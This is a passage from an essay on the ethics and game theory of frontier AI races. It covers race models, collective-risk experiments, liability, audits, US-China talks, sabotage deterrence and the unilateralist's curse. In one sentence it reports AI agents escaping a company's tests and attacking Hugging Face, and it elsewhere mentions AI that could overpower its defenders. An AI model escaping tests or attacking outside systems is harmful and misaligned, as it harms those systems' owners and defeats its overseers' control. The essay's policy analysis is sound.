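| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
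|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In these cases, having more teams or more information usually increases the danger. One exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams then makes a disaster less likely, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

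Only the winner's precautions matter in this model. A careful team that adds precautions lowers its own score, and if it then loses, those precautions protect nobody. Dropping out works better, because if four of five teams leave the race, the last one will win whatever it does and has no reason to take any risk. This contradicts the fear that a reckless developer will become more dangerous once the careful ones stop. But it assumes that nobody else will join the race and that a team can make its AI completely safe whenever it wants to, which no frontier developer can promise.

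Later models change these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race lasts many rounds, and teams that act safely pay more and advance more slowly. In its main version, the risk from unsafe development falls only on the team that takes it. This assumption suits a product that might ruin its maker, but catastrophic AI risk falls on everyone.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that share the danger. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It gets the full benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance of leading the market, but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. In the main scenario, all three spend 50% of their computing power on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that slowed them all to the pace that is best for them jointly would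 lower that chance to 6%.

If only one developer slows to that pace, the other two go from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. One developer's restraint therefore leads its rivals to slow down somewhat, but achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on how valuable market leadership is compared with everything else a developer would lose in a catastrophe. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

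The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when two firms would voluntarily stop developing a technology. In their first model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), further development can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop, but only if the other does too. If each can immediately see when the other stops, one firm can stop knowing its rival will follow. If detection is slow, both may continue until disaster strikes. Each would also prefer to stop second, and faster detection can strengthen this temptation by reducing what a firm loses by waiting.

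Their second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms pause and resume while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond that knowledge. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, both racing and holding back are stable, and at high levels only holding back is. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while has more to gain from breaking a pause.

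Knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop as well, whereas knowing that a rival is close behind tempts a leader to cut corners. This difference explains the apparent conflict with Armstrong and his colleagues, who found that information usually adds danger.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on whoever is furthest ahead. On either model, if four of the five developers stop and the fifth was already ahead of them, they haven't reduced the danger at all. If one of the four was leading, they have gained time until the fifth catches up.

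*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, one of which may be ahead. A country that races is more likely to win, but its AI has only an 85% chance of being safe. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W. If two equally capable countries both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. A country that broke the pause could expect only 0.85, even if it were certain to win, so neither gains by breaking the pause if W is below 0.3. Whether a country would gain by breaking the pause therefore depends largely on how bad it thinks coming second would be.

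People don't always behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in an AI race game responded to what their opponents had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that a careful developer could find it harder to stay careful once its restraint has made it lose the lead.

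### Whether covering encourages default

Miller and Cohen worry that if some actors cover for defaulters, more will default. This worry is serious when 100 units of precaution are needed. If the fifth developer expects the others to stop at 20 units each, it knows that refusing to contribute will expose everyone, itself included, to the catastrophe. If it expects them to cover for it, it can expect to be just as safe without supplying its 20 units. But two other developers may reason the same way. The remaining two can bear only 40 units each, so the total would fall to 80. A promise to cover could therefore leave everyone less safe than a refusal to cover that persuaded all five to contribute.

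The threat to refuse works only if the fifth developer believes it. To carry it out, the other four would have to allow a catastrophe they could have prevented, killing people who had no part in the dispute and perhaps themselves. The fifth may reasonably doubt that they would do this. Even if the threat would have been useful earlier, withholding the last 20 units gives the fifth no reason to contribute once it has defaulted and time is running out. It is better for the four to cover the shortfall now and, if anyone has the power to do so, to penalize the defaulter later.

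The worry also depends on how efforts combine. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Someone who contributes less under the weakest-link rule lowers the result for everyone, including himself, whereas under the best-shot rule he loses nothing if someone else makes the effort. So developers are more likely to leave safety research to others than to count on others' restraint to make their own models safe. A developer that refuses to slow down is probably after the profits or the lead, which it would want even if nobody covered for it.

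A milder version of the problem is that developers may use better safety methods as a reason to go faster. Gan considers a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research. If the three developers kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he considers, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain in safety. Covering for another actor is therefore less effective, but still worthwhile.

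### Experiments with a joint target

Researchers have tested whether people cover for one another when all of them will suffer if the group misses a target. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put people into groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, each player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it didn't, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version of the game.

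A fair share was €20, or €2 a round. If one player gave nothing, the others had to give €24 each, and if two gave nothing, the other four had to give €30 each. Three players could make up for the other three only by giving everything they had.

Covering could still be in a player's own interest. With a 90% risk, a player who gave nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4, while one who covered for two defaulters in a successful group kept €10. With a 50% risk, a player who gave nothing could expect to keep €20 even if the group failed, the same as someone who gave a fair share in a successful group. With a 10% risk, giving nothing was clearly more profitable.

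About half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and the others narrowly missed it. Groups generally failed at the lower risks. So even when people had a strong selfish reason to succeed and could see exactly how much was missing, they often fell slightly short of covering the gap.

Later experiments gave players unequal amounts of money. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the six players started with between €20 and €60, and those with less made a disproportionate effort. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found the same. So the people who cover for others are not always those who can best afford it. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, found that inequality made groups less likely to succeed when the risk of losing everything was 50%.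 In the groups that did succeed, rich players tended to signal early that they would give more, and the inequality shrank as the game went on.

Talking mainly helps those who are already willing to cooperate. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected to happen. Committed free riders didn't change their behaviour, but cooperative players became better at continuing to contribute after the group had fallen behind. This suggests that talks between careful AI developers could be useful even if a reckless one ignores them.

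Uncertainty about the threshold is more damaging. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, experiments have found that groups can coordinate well when they know the threshold, but coordination collapses when they don't. People still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

A variation on the original game shows why. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere from €100 to €140, and a group that misses it has a 90% chance of losing everything. Within that range, each extra euro lowers the chance of loss by 2.25 percentage points. That reduction is worth 45 cents to a player with €20 left, and €2.70 to six such players together. If the target is known to be €120, the euro that reaches it is worth €18 to that player, because it removes the whole 90% risk.

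AI developers face a severe form of this uncertainty because nobody knows how much precaution is enough. They also act on behalf of others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) let groups elect representatives to play for them. Players tended to elect selfish representatives, who held back until fairer players made up nearly all of the shortfall. Voters and shareholders might likewise reward leaders who leave the sacrifice to others. These results give some support to Miller and Cohen's worry, though they also show that people cover for defaulters when the danger is great enough.

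In other respects the experiments are a poor guide to AI. The players had only tens of euros at stake, and failure hurt nobody else. More importantly, every euro counted the same whoever gave it, and nobody could win a market by refusing to contribute. We can therefore learn more from the experiments about paying for defences than about restraint, because a rival who refuses to show restraint also creates danger that contributions to a common fund don't automatically remove.

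*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) describes three strategies: give early to signal willingness, give a fair share in every round, or wait and make up whatever is missing at the end. Waiting is especially risky with AI because nobody can build a year's worth of defences in the week before a dangerous model's release, whereas a player in the game can still put €4 into the fund in the last round.

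### What covering can mean

The four developers that have stopped can't hold back on the fifth's behalf, but they can try to reduce its 10% risk in other ways, such as sharing their safety methods. The table shows the effect of a method that halves the risk from any model whose developer uses it, assuming developers don't respond by taking more risks.

| What the developers do | Chance of a catastrophe |
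|---|---|
| All five go ahead as before | 41% |
| All five go ahead, and four use the method | 27% |
| All five go ahead and use the method | 23% |
| Four stop, and the fifth goes ahead as before | 10% |
| Four stop, and the fifth uses the method | 5% |

The fifth developer is more likely to adopt a method that takes little effort to use, so covering for it may mean doing the tedious work of turning a research paper into software that a rival can use the same day. It also means choosing carefully what to share, because some safety methods could speed the fifth developer up. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, point out that training models on people's judgements of their answers has arguably been crucial to making AI commercially successful as well as safer. They also discuss the argument that preventing small accidents removes warnings that might persuade the public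 to ban dangerous research. But they doubt that such warnings would come in time, and think it ethically questionable to let people come to harm for the sake of a ban that might never happen.

The four developers, or a government, could also pay for the fifth's precautions. Cash would be a poor choice, because the fifth could spend it on precautions it would have taken anyway and use the money it saved to train a larger model. Security engineers, independent testers or computing power set aside for safety tests would be harder to divert. Some race models leave out this kind of help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and lists this assumption among its limitations.

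Defences don't need the fifth developer's cooperation. Better ventilation, faster vaccines and more secure software protect people whichever company's model someone misuses. If defences stopped half of the catastrophes that the fifth developer's model would otherwise cause, they would also cut the remaining risk from 10% to 5%. Defences are less promising against an AI capable enough to overpower the people defending themselves. Because contributions to defences mostly add up, the earlier dispute about fair shares applies to them directly.

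The four developers can also cover for the fifth by changing what it stands to gain from racing. Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to share any extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses the idea with the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which sharing the prize amounts to lowering enmity. When μ is 2 and the teams know nothing about their capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster among five teams from 60% to 20%. The four can make such a promise without the fifth's agreement, but it helps only if the fifth believes it. AI Safety Fundamentals notes that a leading developer may be unable to credibly promise to share its gains, which gives others a reason to take risks to get ahead.

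For the same reason, developers that stop should let outsiders confirm it. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may be willing to stop once it knows that its rival has, so the four might persuade the fifth by proving that it no longer has anyone to outrun. (Penalties and bans change incentives too, but they raise the separate question of what one actor may do to another.)

If Karnein and Stemplowska are right that those who comply must sometimes cover for those who don't, the duty to cover for a reckless rival is a duty to do these things, within the same limits on how much anyone must sacrifice. A developer that stops its own dangerous work but keeps a cheap and effective safety method secret hasn't done enough. If it shares the method, helps to pay for defences and offers the fifth developer a share of the gains, it may still fail to remove the last 10%, but then only the fifth is to blame.

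## What the able may do to make others comply

A developer that can't hold back on a rival's behalf may still be able to change what the rival does. Caney describes this using the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between first-order responsibilities to deal with a problem oneself and second-order responsibilities to see that others meet their first-order ones. For climate change, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, first-order responsibilities are to cut emissions, help people adapt or pay for either. A government acts on a second-order responsibility when it taxes carbon or subsidises clean energy.

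A developer that tests its model before releasing it meets a first-order responsibility. A government meets a second-order one when it makes every developer run such tests, and so does an engineer who tells a regulator that her employer skipped them. The duty to help rivals organise is also second-order.

Making a defaulter do its share avoids the unfairness of covering for it. If the fifth of the five developers supplies its 20 units of precaution, the other four needn't supply 25 each. But someone still has to take on the burden of making the fifth comply, and the fifth may have a fair objection to the means.

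The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a duty not to undermine other people's attempts to deal with the problem. Some fossil fuel companies have reportedly gone to great lengths to undermine such attempts. An AI developer could take every precaution with its own models and still break this duty by paying lobbyists to defeat a law that would hold its rivals to the same standard. It would be different if the developer opposed the law because it thought the law would make people less safe, though outsiders may find it hard to tell which motive it had.

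### Six responses to defaulters

Giving the extra work to others is only one of the six responses to non-compliance that Caney lists. All six have counterparts for AI.

| Response | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the target | Accept more warming | Accept a higher chance of catastrophe |
| Reallocate duties | Ask other countries to cut emissions further | Ask careful developers to pay for defences |
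| Put burdens on third parties | Build a dam that displaces indigenous people | Restrict chip sales in a way that also deprives foreign hospitals |
| Put burdens on defaulters | Let victims do things to defaulters that would normally be wrong | Let threatened states block or sabotage a reckless project |
| Compromise other ideals | Flood a place of great natural value | Keep some AI research secret |
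| Change incentives | Subsidise clean technology | Make developers pay for the harm they cause |

Lowering the target can make people safer. Suppose a year's pause would cut the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points but has only a one in ten chance of winning everyone's agreement. A three-month pause would cut it by two points and has an even chance of being agreed. The expected reduction is then one point for the shorter pause and half a point for the longer one. But defaulters may learn that they can set the target for everyone else by refusing whatever they dislike.

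Burdens on third parties are the hardest to justify, because these people neither created the danger nor refused to help. If a government stopped all chip exports to a region to keep them from one reckless company, it would also slow down a hospital there that uses AI to read scans. Caney thinks that anyone weighing such a policy for the climate must count its effects on health, poverty and everything else that matters to people, rather than considering the climate in isolation. The same applies to AI, so a government that restricts chips should count the harm to patients. A defaulter has a weaker complaint than the hospital, since it can usually end the burden by complying.

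Open publication, which scientists value, is another ideal that can be overridden. Most people would regret a rule that kept research on dangerous AI methods secret, but they might accept it if it stopped a reckless developer from getting those methods. Such a rule would also make it harder for outsiders to check the developers that do comply.

Caney argues that what an actor should do depends on how much it already has and what it can change, so he expects more of Germany than of Bangladesh. He also points out that some opportunities don't last, as when a treaty expires or an old power station needs replacing. A government deciding whether to let a company build a data centre can attach safety conditions to its permission, but it will have less leverage once the data centre is running.

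### Promises, audits and licences

The mildest way to influence a defaulter is to publicize its conduct. Caney suggests that campaigners use the regular reviews under the Paris climate agreement to rank governments by how ambitious their promises are and how well they keep them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives campaigners some AI promises to track. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed it on 29 September 2026. The document is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

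Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control in the accord. The companies will monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. Outside auditors will assess both the monitoring and the internal team, and an independent committee of the board will review the audits and make the company fix any problems. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

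The companies have since agreed on some dates. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. Their board committees also "will aim to" meet by then.

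Companies can agree on a voluntary accord quickly and change it easily, which matters when models improve every few months. Within ten weeks of signing, the companies had deadlines that outsiders could check. But each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The accord also does nothing about developers that didn't sign it, and a reckless company is more likely than a careful one to stay out.

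The accord's promises might still gain some legal force. Baker Botts notes that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. The commission could have a case against a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it. The task force is also considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies, and its report is due around the start of February 2027.

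Illinois has legislated for audits of frontier developers in SB 315. An audit law binds companies that would not volunteer, and it protects careful developers from losing business to rivals that skip the expense. But a single American state has little power over a developer in Beijing. The value of an audit also depends on the standard applied, since an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety plan even if the plan is poor.

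The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and restrict a dangerous model's availability in the European market or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to American and Chinese companies that want European customers.

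They have gaps, however. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission reads the duty to report incidents as covering cybersecurity breaches, but that neither its guidelines nor the industry's code of practice binds a court. The Act also does much less about models that aren't yet on the market. If a developer trained a dangerous model in the United States and used it only for its own research, European regulators would have little power over the model, even though Europeans would be exposed to much of the danger.

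A licence would close that gap by requiring approval before training or release, which could prevent a catastrophe instead of punishing the company afterwards. But LawAI points out that approval depends on regulators telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which is difficult while experts disagree. Licences may also protect established companies from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that create such a "moat".

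### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

A liability law lets a developer make its own decisions but makes it pay for the harm they cause. However, an AI catastrophe could cost more than any company has, and a company that can't pay the full damages is what lawyers call judgment-proof. A company that can pay at most $400 billion has no more financial reason to avoid a disaster costing $10 trillion than one costing $400 billion, because it would lose everything either way.

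Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay for all the damage it causes, the other frontier developers pay the rest. Each would pay in proportion to how risky it is, under a formula based on factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. Suppose one of five developers causes $1 trillion of damage and can pay only $400 billion. The other four would together owe the remaining $600 billion.

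| Developer | Share of the other four's total risk score | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A, which caused the disaster | – | $400 billion |
| B | 40% | $240 billion |
| C | 30% | $180 billion |
| D | 20% | $120 billion |
| E | 10% | $60 billion |

This gives the other developers a financial reason to care about A's precautions. If A has a 1% chance of causing this disaster in a given year, the other four can together expect to lose $6 billion. A safety tool that halved A's risk would save them $3 billion a year, so they would gain by building it together and giving it to A for free. Friedman expects developers to share safety methods, to require audits of one another, and perhaps to insure one another as large American law firms do. He suggests an explicit exemption from competition law so that they can do this without legal risk.

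*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly proposes a not-for-profit insurer that frontier developers would own together. It cites the American nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which it describes as critical to that industry's self-regulation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that compulsory insurance might even increase developers' profits, because each developer gains if the others are careful. One company's accident could turn the public against all of them, as the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident hurt the whole nuclear industry.

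American nuclear operators already share liability. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, private insurance covers the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident. If the damage exceeds that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which makes roughly $15 billion available. Insurers paid about $71 million for Three Mile Island, well within the $140 million of private cover then available, so the accident didn't test the shared liability. The $15 billion is also small compared with the damage an AI catastrophe could do.

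A may take more risks if others pay for part of its disasters, which economists call moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is that nobody else should have to pay until A has nothing left. A would then be no better protected than it is now, when its victims bear the losses it can't cover. But he admits that bankrupting a developer could backfire if the developer was close to an important safety discovery or if a less careful company bought its assets.

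Fairness is a harder problem. Even if developer E had supplied its full 20 units of precaution every year and begged A to do the same, it would still owe $60 billion. The law would be making E pay for A's failure. Cohen and Murphy would presumably object, but Karnein and Stemplowska could reply that the victims' needs matter more than E's complaint. The complaint is also weaker if E had a real chance to influence A and didn't try. But competing companies guard their secrets, so E might have had no way of knowing what A was doing.

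The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a law that would spare E. Frontier developers would have to pay for any catastrophic harm their models cause, even if nobody could prove carelessness. Harm would count as catastrophic if, for instance, it killed 100 people. Only the developers that helped make the model would pay. This fits the view that those who create a danger must deal with it, but it leaves victims without full compensation when those developers run out of money.

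Neither law can compensate anyone after human extinction. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil accepts that some harms would leave nobody able to sue or collect damages. He would let courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. That works only if developers have smaller accidents first. Trout (2024) would instead have the government charge every developer a fee in advance, based on how much risk experts think it creates, and use the money to help fund safety research. A careful developer would then pay less from the start, whether or not anyone could sue after a disaster. But the fees would depend on the kind of expert estimates that have proved unreliable in surveys.

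In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes rewarding developers for voluntary certification. Those certified by a government-approved private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This might attract companies that would fight a compulsory law, but it would also give certified developers less reason to be careful, so the certifiers would have to be very good.

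### Agreements between states

The United States has little legal power over a Chinese developer that does no business there, and the same is true of China and American developers, so the two governments would have to agree. The legal scholar Eric Posner argues in *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice* that a treaty is feasible only if every state judges itself better off with it than without it. If he is right, a country behind in AI may refuse to stop unless it gets something in return, such as access to the leader's most useful models.

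Paying defaulters seems to reward bad behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Posner and his co-author David Weisbach recognise this danger in climate policy, where powerful states might demand so much compensation that others bear more than their fair share of the burden. A state might even start a reckless AI project so that others would pay it to stop. But people who might die in a catastrophe have good reason to prefer an unfair treaty to none. A treaty could make such tactics less tempting by rewarding only precautions that outsiders can verify and offering every state the same terms.

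The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would meet for their new dialogue by November. According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same month as Berkowitz's report that they also planned to exchange methods for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

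Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement, and quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

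None of this obliges either country to slow down, but the incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents escaped from an American company's tests and attacked a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake the attack for an act of war. A call from Washington within the hour could persuade them otherwise if the two governments already trusted the channel.

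A state can also restrict a rival without its agreement by refusing to sell it chips. Bessent said after the summit that the United States would go on restricting China's access to the most advanced chips, though VOA notes that it licenses some sales. Restrictions can slow a developer that ignores every appeal, without violence. But they encourage China to make its own chips, and the United States would lose its leverage once China did. Because the United States also wants to stay ahead, Chinese officials can reasonably doubt that the restrictions are meant for safety, which may make them less willing to agree to a joint slowdown.

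### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, later Meta's chief AI officer, makes the most severe proposal. They argue that a major power would stop a rival's AI project if it could, rather than let the rival gain overwhelming superiority or risk losing control of the AI. A state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then disable a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. If every state expects its rivals to respond this way, none has much to gain from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

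Deterrence is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on trust or on a defaulter's good will. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers already deter one another in this way, and they want to make that deterrence more stable. They suggest, for example, that states make clear what would provoke an attack and build large data centres away from cities.

Using force to make others comply also has some moral support. A person may use force against someone who is about to kill her, and the duty not to endanger others is stricter than the duty to rescue them. A state whose people might die because of a foreign company's experiment could claim to be defending them. In Caney's terms, the state would be putting a burden on a defaulter. But self-defence normally requires that the threat be imminent, that nothing gentler would work and that the harm be proportionate. International law is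 stricter. Under the UN Charter, states may use force in self-defence only if an armed attack occurs, and training an AI model isn't obviously an armed attack, however dangerous it is.

Critics, including analysts at the research organisation RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a state could easily misjudge how close a rival is to a dangerous AI system. A developer could also spread its training across several sites or move it underground. An attack might only delay the project while convincing the victim that it must win the race to be safe. The attacked state may also have nuclear weapons, so the strike could lead to nuclear war.

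Suppose a strike on a data centre has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, or ten million deaths in expectation. If the strike lowers the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves only eight million lives in expectation, but a reduction of 0.5 points saves 40 million. So the decision could depend on whether the reduction is 0.1 or 0.5 points, and nobody can measure the danger that precisely. Even the larger reduction might not justify the strike, because the attacker would itself kill people who had done nothing wrong, such as the data centre's cleaners.

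Covert sabotage of a single training run avoids most of these deaths and is easier to justify. But the victim might not know who did it, or might mistake it for an ordinary fault, and then it wouldn't deter anyone.

### The most mistaken actor

When several actors can each do something that affects everyone, the one that decides to do it may be the one that has made the biggest mistake, even if none of them is selfish or stupid. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

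Suppose five states are each able to sabotage a foreign AI project. Each studies the evidence separately and has a one in five chance of misjudging whether sabotage would do more harm than good. If it would do more harm, each state has an 80% chance of leaving the project alone, but the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If any state may act on its own judgement, the harmful attack therefore happens about two-thirds of the time.

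| Rule for deciding | Chance of an attack that would do harm | Chance of an attack that would do good |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may attack | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| At least three must agree | 6% | 94% |
| All five must agree | Less than 0.1% | 33% |

Requiring unanimity has the opposite fault, because one mistaken state can block something that would make everyone safer. A joint slowdown that every developer must accept faces this problem. A majority vote does much better in both cases if the states' mistakes are independent, but it won't help if all five rely on the same faulty intelligence report.

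Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which an actor in this position should be less ready to act alone than its own judgement suggests. It could discuss its evidence with the others, or act only if it thinks most of them would agree. An actor that can't consult anyone can still reason that if an attack were a good idea, one of the others would probably have made it already.

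The unilateralist's curse is an argument against reckless developers as well as saboteurs. If five companies can each build a dangerous model and four think it too risky, the fifth will build it, and that company is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. This gives the others, and governments, a reason not to leave the decision to each company separately. Zuckerberg's view that each developer can decide for itself when to slow down doesn't solve this problem, because even a developer that sincerely wants to be safe may be the most mistaken of the five.

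However, the principle doesn't settle who should count as a member of the group. A majority of those able to act can be a tiny fraction of the people whose lives are in danger. Three of five developers might vote to keep racing because all five profit from it, or two superpowers might agree on a level of risk that suits them both.

### People who bear the risk without a say

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar problem with geoengineering, which means deliberately intervening in the climate, for instance by blocking some sunlight. If one country did this to cool the planet, it might disrupt the monsoon that Indian farmers depend on. So it would be troubling for a few countries to act on their own, and a legitimate decision would need a process that included the whole world.

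A state that stops a developer from building a dangerous model makes a decision for the whole world, just as the developer does by building it. If the United States and China agreed to halt frontier AI for ten years, a patient in Brazil might die for lack of a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. She has no vote in either country. Anyone who objects to developers risking her life should also object to two governments deciding how long she must wait without consulting her government.

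Governments can end a pause that turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can reverse human extinction. So when no legitimate world body exists, an able actor has more justification for a temporary measure than for releasing a model that might kill everyone. This doesn't excuse every pause, because the deaths of patients during a pause are also irreversible. It supports pauses with an end date, a review, and exceptions for medical uses that add little danger.

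People can have a say without every state having a veto. Giving every state a veto would bring back the problem of unanimity, with nearly two hundred states, instead of five, that might each be mistaken. The United States and China could open their incident channel to other countries, which currently might hear of an accident only if one of the two chooses to tell them. They could also let governments without frontier developers question safety test results, and compensate poor countries that lose from a slowdown. On climate change, Caney likewise recommends working through existing institutions, however imperfect, while pressing for better ones.

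An elected legislature has a better claim to decide than a company does, because voters can remove it. It can properly license developers in its own country, which is also how a state meets its existing duty to prevent harm abroad. Its claim is weaker when it coerces people abroad who never voted for it. It could argue, often correctly, that those people would want protection from a reckless developer, but the developer's own government could argue with equal confidence that the same people would want the cheap medicine the developer's AI might make possible.

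There may be no time to consult anyone. A passer-by may break down a stranger's door to save a child from a fire without first looking for the owner. But anyone who saw the smoke would agree that the house was on fire, whereas the danger from an AI project may be disputed. A state that thinks a foreign AI project is about to cause a catastrophe should therefore show its evidence, if it possibly can, to other governments that have no stake in the race. If none of them is convinced, the state should suspect that it is mistaken.
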